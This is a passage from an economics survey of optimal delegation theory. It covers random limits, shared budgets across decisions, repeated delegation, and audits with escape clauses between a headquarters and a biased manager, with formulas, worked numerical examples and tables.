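and always forbids everything between *a*₀ and 2*b* − *a*₀. Beyond this gap it may also permit a range whose ends are random. The worst-case loss is *a*₀², which at *b* = 1/2 is about 0.166. The default is then about $4.1 million and the gap ends at about $5.9 million. When the market warrants nothing, the manager wants $5 million, which is equally far from both, so he keeps the default. If headquarters permitted $4.5 million he would take that instead, which is why a random choice among unbroken ranges can't achieve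 the same result.

Randomness does some of the work that payments would do. Let μ(θ) be the average action in state θ and τ(θ) its variance. To keep the manager from exaggerating, a rule must satisfy

$$\tau'(\theta) = 2\,\big(\theta + b - \mu(\theta)\big)\,\mu'(\theta).$$

While the average action is below what the agent wants, he can get a higher average only by accepting more risk. That risk also hurts headquarters, so headquarters stops raising the average once the market warrants an action above 1 − *b*.

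*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), which their joint paper with He incorporates, also covers agents whose bias changes direction. If a manager responds too timidly to the market, headquarters should attach the most risk to middling reports, even where the two parties agree, to make him willing to move away from the middle.

He and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal by finding the distribution of states that is worst for the principal. Apart from lumps of probability at the two extremes, its density falls at the rate 1/*b*, the rate at which a narrow gap stops harming a principal who knows the probabilities. The rule protects against this worst case but performs poorly if the true distribution is more favorable. If all markets are equally likely, the best random rule at *b* = 1/2 has an average loss of about 0.146, against 0.083 for a fixed $5 million.

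The form of the rule also depends on what headquarters doesn't know. If it knows the average state but nothing else about the distribution, it doesn't need gaps. According to He and colleagues, Hu and Li (2023) and Jia (2026) find that a range, or a random choice among ranges, is best in that case. A random cap can also be best when headquarters has no probabilities, if the manager's bias is small in weak markets and grows as markets improve. Headquarters can then let him have his way in weak markets, so it needs no low default.

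### When the bias is unknown

If headquarters knows only that the manager's bias toward overspending is at most *b*, He and colleagues prove that it should use the rule for a bias of exactly *b*. When managers know the market, a better-aligned one never does worse for headquarters than a more biased one given the same permitted set. Suppose the better-aligned manager picks *x* where the more biased one would pick a larger sum *y*. He could have picked *y*, so *x* must be at least as close to what he wants. Headquarters wants less than he does, so *x* is closer to its preferred sum too. Ball and Gao find the opposite because, in their model, a better-aligned manager may work less hard to learn the market.

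Other kinds of ignorance about preferences lead to different limits. According to McGovern and colleagues, Frankel (2014) assumes that the principal knows the distribution of states but not the agent's preferences, and finds that the rules with the best worst-case outcome link several decisions through rankings, budgets or quotas. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) assume that the principal knows the agent's favourite action in each state but little about how he ranks the others. Under their restrictions, the best permitted set is convex (for a single number, a range without gaps), even if she also has no probabilities for the state. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) also study uncertainty about preferences.

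The result of Alonso, Gan and Hu seems to conflict with the default and gap of He and colleagues. A likely explanation is that headquarters must know more about a manager to use a gap. A manager who is offered a range takes his favourite sum or the end of the range nearest to it, however much he minds missing his favourite. But if he is offered only two sums, one on each side of his favourite, he may choose either, depending on whether he finds underspending or overspending worse. He and colleagues assume that managers mind both equally, so a headquarters that doubts this has a reason to avoid gaps.

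### When the agent learns in stages

A manager may have only a hint about the market when headquarters sets his limits, and learn the rest later. Headquarters can then offer a menu of permitted sets. The manager picks a set based on the hint, then picks a sum from that set once he knows the market. Krähmer and Kováč (2016) study this problem with a hint that takes one of two values. Ball and Gao report that the best single permitted set in this model is a range, but whenever a menu does strictly better, the best menu includes a set that isn't a range.

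A gap can help separate the two kinds of manager. If headquarters offered a second range with a higher cap and no gap, everyone would choose it. But if the higher cap comes with a ban on middling sums, a manager who expects a middling market may prefer the lower cap.

In Krähmer and Kováč's model, headquarters does best to offer a single range rather than a menu when the bias is small. Ball and Gao recommend a gap in that case. The results differ because Krähmer and Kováč's manager learns about the market whatever limits he faces, so headquarters doesn't need to reward him for finding out.

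### Could an organisation run a random limit?

He and colleagues describe a two-step procedure. Headquarters first uses a lottery to set the lowest sum it might permit above the default, and announces this floor. The manager then keeps the default or asks for more, and if he asks, a second lottery decides whether he can choose from the range starting at the floor or must take the default. The manager asks whenever his preferred sum is above the midpoint between the default and the floor. The odds of approval don't affect this choice, because a refusal leaves him with the default. He needs to see the floor before choosing, or he would have to weigh the default against all the floors he might face.

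They compare this to capital budgeting, where a project must pass a gate before the firm commits much larger sums, and suggest that such rules could help explain why firms' investment clusters at very low and fairly high levels. The comparison supports the default and the hurdle better than the lottery, because a gate is supposed to stop projects for lack of merit rather than at random. Economists also commonly explain the clustering by adjustment costs that make small changes uneconomic.

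Headquarters would find it difficult to keep to the draw. At *b* = 1/2, He and colleagues' rule leaves the manager with only the default about 46% of the time. About 43% of the time he may also choose from a range that ends at $10 million, and otherwise he may take a single sum above $10 million, which is more than any market warrants. The default alone has a worst-case loss of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a fixed $5 million. So a headquarters that still worries about the worst case after the draw would want to discard the result nearly half the time.

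Headquarters would also find it hard to stick to a refusal. Suppose the announced floor is $10 million and the manager asks for more whenever the market warrants over $2 million. If headquarters considers all those markets equally likely, it will want to invest about $6 million once he asks, and he too would prefer that to the $4.1 million default. If he loses the lottery, both would want to override the result, and a manager who expects an override will ask for more in a different set of markets.

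The manager also can't tell whether headquarters drew lots or just didn't want to spend the money. An outside party could run the draw. Or headquarters could tie the limit to something outside its control and unrelated to the manager's market, such as the cash that other divisions return that year. A firm that already budgets this way may get part of the benefit without a lottery.

Whether a random rule is worth trying depends on the size of the agent's bias. Compared with the best fixed rule, the best random rule cuts the worst-case loss by a third when the bias is $5 million, but by only 5% when it is $2.5 million and about 0.01% when it is $1 million.

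## Several decisions under one limit

The limits described so far apply to a single decision. When a manager runs several markets, headquarters can limit his spending in each one separately or limit only the total. Under a limit on the total, he has to spend less in one market to spend more in another, and he uses what he knows about both to decide how to divide the money.

### How a shared budget cancels a common bias

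Suppose the manager runs two markets. Their states are independent, and in each market he wants to spend $2.5 million more than headquarters would. The best separate caps are $7.5 million each. If one market warrants $6 million and the other $9 million, he spends $7.5 million in each. He knows which market is stronger, but the caps prevent him from acting on it. If headquarters instead gives him the same $15 million as a single sum to divide, he spends $6 million and $9 million, which is what headquarters wants.

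To see why, fix the total at *S* and let him choose the split that minimises

$$(a_1-\theta_1-b)^2+(a_2-\theta_2-b)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a_1+a_2=S.$$

His choice for the first market is

$$a_1=\frac{S}{2}+\frac{\theta_1-\theta_2}{2},$$

and the bias *b* has dropped out. He would like an extra $2.5 million in each market, but every dollar he adds to one comes out of the other, so the two wishes cancel.

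Headquarters has to choose the total before it knows the states, and the best fixed total is $10 million, the average of what the two markets warrant together. Spending in each market then differs from the ideal level by the same amount, 1/2 − (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. The total loss is twice the variance of the average state, or 1/12, compared with 1/6 if headquarters sets spending in each market itself. These losses, like the other figures below for a bias of 0.25, are calculated from the standard model.

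| Limit on two markets | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Headquarters fixes both sums at $5 million | 0.167 |
| Full discretion | 0.125 |
| Separate caps of $7.5 million | 0.083 |
| Fixed total of $10 million | 0.083 |
| Ceiling of about $11.5 million on the total | 0.064 |

A fixed total does only as well as separate caps here, because it forces the manager to spend $10 million even when both markets are weak. A ceiling on the total lets him spend less. Headquarters sets the ceiling as it would a single cap, at the average total it would want across all the cases in which the ceiling binds.

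With only two markets and a small bias, separate caps can still be better. At a bias of $1 million, they give a total loss of 0.0173, compared with 0.0182 for the best ceiling on total spending. This is because separate caps reduce spending in any market near the top of its range, while the ceiling reduces it only when both markets are fairly strong.

The shared budget's advantage grows with the number of markets. With *n* markets and a fixed total, every miss equals the gap between 1/2 and the average state, whose variance is 1/(12*n*). The total loss is therefore *n* times 1/(12*n*), or 1/12 for any number of markets. (For more than two markets, this assumes the manager can choose a slightly negative sum in rare cases.) With ten markets, the typical miss in each is about $0.9 million, compared with $2.0 million under separate caps and $2.9 million if headquarters fixes every sum.

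### The shape of the best shared limit

A ceiling on the total is easy to run, but some other set of permitted combinations might do better. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, Kleiner (2022) searches over all of them by describing each rule through the payoff it gives the agent. Let *x* be the list of actions the agent prefers. With payoffs halved and a term that no rule can affect left out, the best he can do with a permitted set *D* is

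$$U(x)=\max_{a\in D}\ \Big(a\cdot x-\tfrac{1}{2}|a|^2\Big),$$

where *a* · *x* multiplies each action by the matching preferred action and adds up the results, and |*a*|² is the sum of the squared actions. Each permitted combination contributes a flat surface, and *U* follows whichever surface is highest, so it is always convex. Under full discretion it equals |*x*|²/2, and no rule can give the agent more than that.

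Kleiner also proves the converse. Every convex function that nowhere exceeds the full-discretion payoff corresponds to some rule, possibly with lotteries. The function's slope in each state gives the average action. If the function's value is lower than the agent's payoff from taking that action for certain, the rule uses a lottery with the same average action, which lowers his payoff to that value.

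This turns an awkward search over sets into a simpler one over functions. When the biases are constant, the principal's average payoff is, up to a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(x)-b\cdot\nabla U(x)\big],$$

with ∇*U* the list of slopes and *b* the list of biases. The first term reflects the interest she shares with the agent in matching actions to states, and the second the cost to her of actions that are too high.

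For two independent uniform states with the same bias, Kleiner finds that once the bias reaches 1/2, the best rule is to fix the sum of the two decisions. Delegating a single decision becomes worthless at that same bias. So even when headquarters would gain nothing by letting a manager set either market's budget alone, it can halve its loss by letting the manager divide a fixed total between the two.

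When the bias is below 1/2, the best permitted set has a curved boundary and is not convex, so headquarters may permit two combinations of spending but forbid a mixture of them. The uniform distribution suggests why. If one market warrants $8 million more than the other, the right total must lie between $8 million and $12 million, and headquarters loses little by fixing it at $10 million. If the markets warrant equal amounts, the right total can be anything up to $20 million, so the manager's knowledge of it is worth far more. If headquarters could observe the difference between the markets, then at a bias of $2.5 million it would allow a total of up to $15 million when they were alike but only $10 million when they differed by $5 million or more. It can't observe the difference directly, so it has to make the permitted total depend on how the manager divides the money.

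The same thought experiment bounds the gain from a curved set. If headquarters could observe the difference, the loss would fall to 0.057, and it cannot be lower than that when headquarters does not observe it. The plain ceiling gives a loss of 0.064, so at this bias the best curved set reduces the ceiling's loss by at most 11%. Few organisations would accept a complicated boundary for that improvement.

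*Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) gives conditions under which the plain ceiling is optimal. The agent's biases must be constant, and the best limit is then a ceiling on a weighted average of his actions. The permitted combinations form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. McGovern and colleagues summarise the result as holding for quadratic preferences and independent, normally distributed states. If two such states have the same variance, their difference carries no information about their total, so headquarters has no reason to make the permitted total depend on the split.

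Frankel also shows that, under more general conditions, ceilings of this kind bring the principal close to the payoff she would get if she were fully informed, provided there are many independent decisions. The arithmetic above is a simple case, since a total loss of 1/12 spread over a hundred markets is negligible in each. One of his applications is tariff policy, where a limit on a country's average tariff would let it protect one industry more by protecting another less. A separate cap on each product does not allow this.

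### Quotas when the agent's preferences are unknown

Headquarters doesn't need to know the size of the bias to use a fixed total. With the total fixed, the manager's loss differs from headquarters' loss only by terms he cannot change:

$$\sum_i(a_i-\theta_i-b)^2=\sum_i(a_i-\theta_i)^2-2b\Big(S-\sum_i\theta_i\Big)+nb^2.$$

Whatever *b* is, he divides the money as headquarters would.

Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, shows that this property makes rankings, budgets and quotas safe for a principal who doesn't know the agent's preferences. Under such rules, every type of agent she might face behaves the same way, as if he shared her preferences.

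Grading to a curve is a familiar example. *Bounded Institutions* (Listokin 2014) contrasts it with giving a grade to every student who meets a standard. If a school fixes the number of A grades, a lenient teacher and a harsh one who agree about which students are best will give As to the same people. Under a fixed standard, the lenient teacher will give more As. The drawback of a curve is that a teacher who sees that a whole class is unusually strong can't give more As in response.

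That loss shrinks as the number of independent decisions grows, since large groups differ less from the average. According to McGovern and colleagues, Ball and Kattwinkel (2026) bound the errors that quotas cause in finite samples, including errors from setting a quota at the wrong level. They also show that no other way of linking the decisions can improve on their guarantee.

### When one state drives two decisions

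A shared total works well when the manager knows different things about different markets. Koessler and Martimort (2012), in *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions*, instead study a case where a single state determines both decisions. They find that delegation is still always valuable if the two parties conflict more over one decision than the other. The principal can use the spread between the two decisions to get information from the agent.

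Suppose the state of one market determines the right budget for factories and the right budget for advertising, which are equal. The manager wants $9 million too much for factories and $6 million too much for advertising. With either bias alone, headquarters would fix the sum at $5 million. But it can offer two packages:

| Package | Factories | Advertising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak market | $5.4 million | $4.4 million | $9.8 million |
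| Strong market | $4.6 million | $5.6 million | $10.2 million |

The manager wants as much money as possible, but he is keener on factories, so when the market warrants less than $5 million he accepts the smaller total in return for more factory money. The extra factory money works like a payment to him. When the budgets depart slightly from equality, headquarters loses an amount proportional to the square of the departure, while the manager's gain is roughly proportional to the departure itself. Some small spread is therefore worth using, however large the biases are.

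The rule in this example reduces the total loss only from 0.167 to 0.162, though it is not the best possible rule. If the two biases were equal, the spread would hurt one party just as much as the other, so it could not take the place of a monetary payment.

Lotteries can help for a similar reason. Kleiner finds that they improve on the best permitted set when the principal cares little about the decisions on which she and the agent agree. Suppose the manager and headquarters want the same office building, but the choice matters far more to the manager. Headquarters can make that choice less certain whenever he asks for a large factory budget. The risk of getting a different building deters him from exaggerating and matters little to headquarters.

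### When a shared limit does harm

An unweighted total cancels the biases only if they are equal. With biases of $4 million and $1 million in two independent markets, the manager moves $1.5 million from the second market to the first, and the loss under a fixed total rises from 0.083 to 0.128. Separate caps give a loss of 0.083. Headquarters can correct this by weighting the spending in each market, and Kleiner shows that the right weights are proportional to the biases. Each dollar spent in the first market should count four times as much toward the total as a dollar spent in the second, which brings the loss back to 0.083.

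A fixed total works less well when the manager's biases run in opposite directions. If he wants to spend $2.5 million too much in one market and $2.5 million too little in the other, a fixed total lets him fund the excess in the first with what he withholds from the second. The loss is 0.208, more than if headquarters had fixed both sums. Before pooling budgets, headquarters therefore needs to know how the biases compare across decisions, but it doesn't need to know their overall size.

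Correlation between the states weakens the case for pooling even when the biases are equal. If every pair of states has correlation ρ, the total loss under a fixed total is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{12}.$$

With ten markets and a correlation of 1/2 it is 0.46, compared with 0.42 under separate caps when the bias is $2.5 million. A recession or boom moves all the markets together, and the manager can't respond by shifting money among them. Headquarters can partly offset this by tying the total to something it observes itself, such as national sales.

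McGovern and colleagues find that a principal gains nothing from linking decisions if she wants the best worst-case outcome and does not know the joint distribution of the states. This is probably because all the markets might warrant the same amount, in which case she learns nothing from the manager's split. They compare this to a result by Carroll (2017) about a seller who can charge prices. If the seller knows how each of a buyer's valuations is distributed but not how they depend on one another, it is best to sell each item separately.

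A shared limit is also dangerous when the harm comes from a single large action. An annual limit on a factory's toxic discharge suits a substance that slowly accumulates in a lake. But if the substance kills fish at high concentrations, the factory can do great damage within the limit by releasing the whole year's allowance in one day. The standard model leaves out this risk because it assumes the agent dislikes a large miss in any one decision as much as the principal does. If the agent doesn't share that dislike, the principal needs to cap each action as well as the total.

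Individual caps can be useful even without such harms. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World*, models a person who knows he will later be tempted to spend too much. A minimum-savings rule is in effect a ceiling on his total spending. Galperti finds that the person may also want to cap spending on particular goods, with or without the savings rule, even though these caps distort his choice among goods. He does not want such caps if there is only one good, or if he will later learn only how valuable present spending is relative to saving.

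### Decisions that arrive one at a time

The calculations so far let the manager see all the states before he divides the money. If he must spend in one market before he learns about the next, he saves too much in some years and too little in others. With a fixed total, the bias still cancels, but the best plan he can follow leaves a total loss of

$$\frac{1}{12}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

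For ten decisions this loss is 0.24, nearly three times the loss when he sees everything in advance but well below the 0.42 of separate caps. The errors are concentrated at the end. His typical error is about $0.3 million on the first decision and $3.6 million on the last, when he has to spend exactly what is left. An annual budget that lapses if unspent has this weakness.

In a longer relationship, the principal can also use future discretion as a reward. In *Repeated Delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2018) study an agent who assesses a stream of projects and would like to adopt every one, while the principal wants only the good ones. In the published version (2020), the principal either delegates the choice each period or freezes adoption, in which case both get nothing. To persuade the agent to turn down a bad project today, she lets him adopt some bad projects later.

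The principal's promises have to be believable, and she can't commit to reward the agent indefinitely. Each bad project she owes him makes the relationship less valuable to her, and if she owed too many, she would prefer to freeze adoption. Lipnowski and Ramos show that the best equilibria take the form of a budget with two regimes and that the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time. The organisation then earns less revenue, but at a higher yield, because it adopts fewer projects and chooses them more conservatively.

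Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014), in *The Burden of Past Promises*, reach a similar conclusion about an owner who cannot see whether her preferred project was available when her employee chose a different one. The firm goes from flexible to rigid, and its profits decline. In this model, the decline is part of the best arrangement available to an owner whose promises must be credible, though an outsider might blame it on bureaucracy.

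An agent can also lose all discretion when a designer sets the rules for the whole relationship. Martellini and Menzio (2023) study how to regulate a firm's hiring when only the firm observes how well an applicant suits it. The limits on each decision depend on the firm's earlier hires, and the regulator eventually takes control away from the firm permanently.

In all these models of repeated choice, the principal disciplines the agent without checking what he saw. A firm can often pay to check. In Malenko (2019), headquarters replenishes a spending account over time and audits the larger projects.

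## Audits and escape clauses

So far, headquarters has had no independent way to learn what a market warrants. If it can pay to check, it can hold the manager to a tighter limit and make exceptions in cases it has verified.

The economic theory of such checks starts with *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which studies people whose random incomes are hidden from others unless someone pays to verify them. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) describes the central case as a contract between an investor and an entrepreneur. The best contract resembles a debt, and the investor checks the entrepreneur's income only when the entrepreneur reports that it is low. The entrepreneur has no reason to falsely report a low income, because that report triggers a check.

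Townsend's investor and entrepreneur can pay each other, and they disagree completely about who should get the money. A delegation problem has no payments, but the manager and headquarters partly agree, since both want to spend more in a stronger market.

### How an escape clause works

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds audits to the general delegation model of Amador and Bagwell. Headquarters first announces which sums the manager may choose without an audit and which it will allow after each possible audit result. The manager, who knows the market, then decides whether to request an audit. If he does, headquarters pays the cost and learns the exact state of the market. The manager then chooses from the sums the rule allows.

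A *threshold with an escape clause* has a free limit and a higher trigger. The manager may spend any sum up to the limit without an audit. If the market warrants more than the trigger, he can request an audit and receive exactly what the market warrants. If he requests one in a weaker market, headquarters punishes him, for example by allowing him less than he could have had without asking. Halac and Yared point out that many pension plans work similarly. Savers must keep a minimum in the plan unless they can document special circumstances.

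The audits also reduce overspending by managers who never ask for one. Under the $7.5 million cap from the original example, a manager whose market warrants $1 million spends $3.5 million. Headquarters would like to prevent this, but a lower cap would also restrict him in strong markets. An escape clause lets it handle strong markets separately and set a lower cap for weak ones. The manager can't avoid that cap by claiming that a weak market is strong, because the audit would expose him.

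Auditing every case is never optimal, however cheap audits are. In the weakest markets, a small fixed sum is close enough to the right amount that the error costs headquarters less than an audit would.

Halac and Yared prove that if audits are cheap enough, and worth using at all, a threshold with an escape clause is the best possible rule. The alternative is to audit some requests but let the manager take certain larger sums without an audit. He could then avoid an audit by taking one of the larger sums, so headquarters has to make those sums so large that he doesn't want them in the markets it means to audit. But in slightly stronger markets he then overspends. This loss doesn't shrink as audits get cheaper, so once they are cheap enough, it is better to audit all the larger requests too. The published version, Halac and Yared (2020), has the same main result.

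If the manager wants more money whatever the market conditions, the threshold form is best at any audit cost that makes auditing worthwhile. Harris and Raviv assume such a manager in their model of capital budgeting. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019) find a similar rule for an agent who always wants the same decision, when the principal has her own signal about the case. She grants his wish if the signal is favourable. Otherwise she refuses unless he appeals, and an appeal always leads to verification.

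### How the audit cost determines the limit

The standard model gives simple formulas for the best threshold with an escape clause, calculated below. Let *k* be the cost of an audit to headquarters, in the same units as its loss. An audit with *k* = 0.01 costs headquarters as much as missing the right investment by $1 million.

Suppose headquarters audits every state above a trigger *x*. If the free limit is below *b*, the manager always spends exactly the limit when he doesn't ask, because even in the weakest market he wants *b*. The best limit is then the average of the unaudited states, *x*/2. The average loss is

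$$L(x)=\frac{x^3}{12}+k(1-x).$$

The derivative is *x*²/4 − *k*, which is zero at *x* = 2√*k*. The free limit is therefore √*k*, and headquarters grants requests when the market warrants more than twice that. Substituting gives a loss of

$$k-\tfrac{4}{3}k^{3/2}.$$

At the trigger, the limit is too low by √*k*. This costs headquarters exactly *k*, the same as an audit.

The formulas hold when *k* is less than *b*². If audits cost more than that, headquarters does better to drop the escape clause and use the ordinary cap of 1 − *b*. For a trigger above 2*b*, the best limit is *x* − *b*, so the loss from the miss at the trigger is only *b*², which is less than the cost of the audit. With a bias of $2.5 million, the results are as follows.

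| Cost of an audit | Free limit | Headquarters grants requests above | Share of markets audited | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | $0.5 million | $1 million | 90% | 0.0023 |
| 0.01 | $1 million | $2 million | 80% | 0.0087 |
| 0.04 | $2 million | $4 million | 60% | 0.0293 |
| More than 0.0625 | $7.5 million | No requests | None | 0.0417 |

At *k* = 0.01, the loss is about a fifth of what it is under a cap alone, and most of that remaining loss is the cost of the audits. Even in markets that warrant less than $2 million, where no audits take place, the average loss falls from 0.0625 to 0.0033.

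Cheap review before spending makes the manager's free zone narrower, because headquarters would rather look at a case than let the manager's bias affect it. In this model, the free limit jumps from $2.5 million to $7.5 million as the cost of an audit rises past 0.0625.

The jump is due to the uniform distribution. If markets follow a bell curve, headquarters may do best to give the manager a real choice below the limit and also audit requests above it. The calculation also assumes that the thousandth audit costs as much as the first. If an organisation sends 80% of its decisions to the same few reviewers, the cost per audit will probably rise, which is a reason for a higher limit.

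These limits are the best among rules with a threshold and an escape clause. In the standard model, Halac and Yared's condition for ruling out every other kind of rule is that *k* is below *b*³/3, or about 0.0052 for this bias. Here *k* is 0.01, which is above that bound, so some other kind of rule might do better.

### When it is better to audit only middle requests

If audits are somewhat more expensive, headquarters may want to audit medium-sized requests and approve larger ones without an audit. Halac and Yared prove this with an example that has uniform states and squared losses. The example below is a slightly improved version of theirs.

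Suppose a manager has a bias of $1 million and the audit cost is 0.012. That cost is more than *b*², so the best threshold rule is a plain cap of $9 million. Now suppose headquarters forbids unaudited sums between $4 million and $8 million.

| Market warrants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to $3 million | The manager spends $1 million too much, as before |
| $3–5 million | He spends $4 million |
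| $5–6 million | He requests an audit and gets what the market warrants |
| $6–7 million | He requests an audit and gets up to $1 million more than the market warrants |
| Above $7 million | He spends $1 million too much, up to the cap of $9 million |

The average loss falls by about 7% compared with the cap alone. Much of the gain comes from markets that warrant $3–5 million, where headquarters doesn't audit. The manager would like to spend somewhat more than $4 million there, but the next sum he can take without an audit is $8 million, which is too much even for him. Headquarters also saves the cost of auditing the strongest markets. But it has to allow some overspending after an audit, because otherwise the manager would take the $8 million.

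Halac and Yared report that, for some parameters, a rule with several separate audited ranges does better than a single middle range, a threshold with an escape clause, or no audits.

### When headquarters can change its mind after an audit

Few organisations could keep to the rule in the middle-audit example. Headquarters must let a manager overspend even after it has learned exactly what his market warrants. It must also punish him if he requests an audit in a market that warrants $4.5 million, although both of them would then prefer to spend $4.5 million.

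Halac and Yared therefore consider a headquarters that keeps its promise to audit on request but can revise the permitted sums afterwards. After an audit, headquarters allows exactly what the market warrants. If the manager doesn't request an audit, it sets the limit that is best for the markets in which he doesn't request one.

The middle-audit rule then fails. In a market that warrants $4.5 million, the manager wants $5.5 million, so he requests an audit to get $4.5 million instead of $4 million. In a market that warrants $6.8 million, an audit would now get him only that amount, so he takes $8 million without asking. Halac and Yared prove that whenever auditing is worthwhile, the best rule is again a threshold with an escape clause. Their result holds under a condition that squared losses satisfy.

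The limit may be quite different without full commitment, however. With full commitment, headquarters is indifferent between auditing and not auditing at the trigger. Without it, the manager decides when to ask, so the trigger depends on how much trouble a request causes him.

In the earlier example, the manager has a bias of $2.5 million and an audit costs 0.01. Headquarters would like a limit of $1 million and a trigger of $2 million. But if a request costs the manager nothing, he can do better than the limit by asking whenever the market warrants more than $1 million. If he asks in all those markets, headquarters will want to lower the limit to $0.5 million for the remaining ones, and he will then ask in half of those too. The limit keeps falling in this way until he asks in practically every market, and headquarters loses 0.01 on average instead of 0.0087.

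If each request also lowers the manager's payoff by 0.01, the limit settles at about $0.19 million. Restoring the original limit and trigger would take a reduction of 0.06. These figures are again arithmetic on the standard model, but Halac and Yared make the general point that a headquarters with full commitment wants requests to place no burden on the manager, while one that can't refuse a justified request may want to make asking burdensome.

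Some escape clauses involve no verification. Tangerås and Gick (2023), in *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment*, cite a Swedish law under which an electricity network firm can ask the regulator to raise its revenue cap. The regulator must then offer a new cap, but the law doesn't set its level. In their model, the regulator can make payments but can't verify the firm's costs, so it must infer them from the firm's reports. A high-cost firm sometimes understates its costs, because the regulator would use an honest report to take away its profit. The clause can still be worth having if the regulator can't write a separate contract in advance for every level of cost.

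### Checking before or after the action

In Halac and Yared's model, the audit takes place before the manager spends the money, so headquarters can use the result to choose the right sum. A later audit can't do that, but it can still deter overspending if the manager expects a penalty.

Cont (2001), in *On Monitoring Timing in Hierarchies*, compares a supervisor, whose early report lets the principal adjust the plan, with an auditor, whose late report lets her punish the agent. Cont finds that the late audit is better when courts will enforce strong punishments. *Timing of Verification Procedures* finds that the late audit is worse when bounded payments make strong incentives costly, or when limited liability means that strong incentives leave the agent with a larger share of the gains. Both models allow payments that depend on what the monitor finds, so they apply only loosely to a manager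 on a fixed salary.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the penalty matters. In the standard model, a manager who spends what the market warrants, instead of what he would like, gives up *b*². Suppose headquarters lets him spend freely, audits a share *p* of his decisions afterwards, detects overspending with probability *d* when it audits, and then imposes a penalty that costs him *P*. He complies if

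$$p\,d\,P\ \ge\ b^2.$$

If his bias is 0.25 and headquarters audits one decision in ten, always detecting overspending when it audits, the penalty must be at least 0.625, ten times what he gains by overspending. If each audit costs 0.01, headquarters loses 0.001 on average, compared with 0.0087 when it reviews requests in advance. If the penalty can't exceed 0.3, however, headquarters has to audit 21% of his decisions, or 42% if an audit detects only half of the overspending.

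An audit after the fact can replace a narrow limit on a manager's discretion only if headquarters is likely to detect a wrong choice and can impose a penalty that matters to the manager. A manager who is about to leave the firm, for instance, may not care about a poor appraisal.

The action should also be reversible. This condition is an inference, not a result of these models, in which a sufficient penalty always deters the manager and leaves nothing to undo. In practice, he may misjudge the market or gamble on not being caught. Headquarters may be able to recover an overpayment to a supplier, but punishing the manager won't restore a building he should not have demolished. The case for a narrow limit and prior review therefore remains for irreversible actions, even when penalties are strong.

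### Random inspection

The inequality above also implies that, with unlimited penalties, headquarters could audit almost nothing and still get full compliance. Halac and Yared consider this implausible and argue that anyone analyzing random audits has to explain what limits the penalties.

In Ahmadzadeh's model, the agent's right to walk away limits how strict the principal can be. A regulator sets a pollution standard for a firm and can't use payments to influence it. The firm always prefers a laxer standard, and only the firm knows the strictest one under which it would stay in business. If the standard is stricter than that, the firm shuts down and both sides get nothing. The regulator can pay to inspect the firm and learn the strictest standard it would accept.

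If the regulator can commit to everything in advance, she divides firms into three groups. She holds the cleanest to a single standard without inspecting them, inspects firms in the middle group at random, and makes the dirtiest close. An honest firm in the middle group gets a laxer standard if she inspects it than if she doesn't, and both standards are laxer than it needs. The extra allowance rewards honesty, and she gives more of it after an inspection because a firm that lied would benefit only if she didn't inspect.

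The regulator never makes inspection certain for a whole range of firms. If she did, she could cut costs by skipping a small share of those inspections and adjusting the standards slightly to keep firms honest.

Committing to such a policy is hard. After learning how much pollution a firm needs, the regulator has to allow it more than that. She also has to keep to the announced odds of inspection. Halac and Yared note that outsiders can easily see whether an organisation carried out a requested audit, but to check a lottery they would have to monitor the draw itself. Ahmadzadeh compares what the regulator can achieve when she can make only some of these promises.

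| What the regulator can commit to | Her best outcome |
|---|---|
| Standards and inspections | Random inspection, with rewards for honesty |
| Standards only | The same as under the best policy without random inspection |
| Inspections only | The same or worse, because she may have to inspect some dirty firms she would rather exclude |
| Inspecting any firm that asks | The same as under the best policy without random inspection, if even the dirtiest firm is worth an inspection |

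A regulator who can commit to standards but not to inspections will still carry out inspections if she announces that a firm that asks for one and doesn't get it will face a standard it can't meet. Skipping the inspection would then force the firm to close, and she would lose the benefit of its production.

The promise to inspect on request is the most modest in the table, and in Ahmadzadeh's model it is often sufficient. Firms that can tolerate the common standard accept it, and the others ask for an inspection. The standard doesn't unravel as the limit did for headquarters, because the firm can shut down. If the regulator tightened the standard, she would lose the dirtiest of the firms that had accepted it.

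In a longer relationship, the principal has other ways to discipline the agent. In *Trust with Evidence*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) studies an agent who must work to learn the state and is biased toward one of two actions. The principal can verify what he found, give him less work or end the relationship. Reducing his workload is always useful to her, even when verification is cheap.

### Imperfect audits

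Real audits may be inconclusive or wrong. If they are sometimes inconclusive but never wrong, headquarters can still deter false requests with a severe enough penalty, but it must also decide how much to allow after an inconclusive audit. If audits can be wrong, headquarters will sometimes punish managers who told the truth, so heavy penalties do harm even when everyone complies.

Halac and Yared conjecture that their results still hold if audits are accurate enough. An audit that reveals nothing is a wasteful procedure, and headquarters has no reason to require one in the standard model.

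Inspection errors do more damage when the principal can't commit. According to Ahmadzadeh, Banks (1989) studied an agent who requests a budget from a principal with no commitment power and an imperfect inspection. Agents just below the cutoff for inspection ask to be inspected because the inspection may not expose them. The arrangement then collapses, and in the only equilibrium all agents make the same request, so the principal learns nothing from it. Ahmadzadeh finds that with perfect inspections, a common limit and inspections on request can persist even without commitment.

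Earlier papers on agents who present evidence found that a principal gains nothing from commitment if the agent wants the same outcome whatever the facts. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, shows that this result depends on the evidence being perfectly accurate.

A principal may also have a choice of tests. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (2025) defines what it means for one test to be more discerning than another for a given type of agent, and proves that the more discerning test can support any rule that the other can. If each type has a most discerning test, the principal loses nothing by using only those tests. This result concerns only which rules are feasible, so a headquarters that pays for its audits may still prefer a cheaper, less discerning one.

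## Formal authority, real authority and advice

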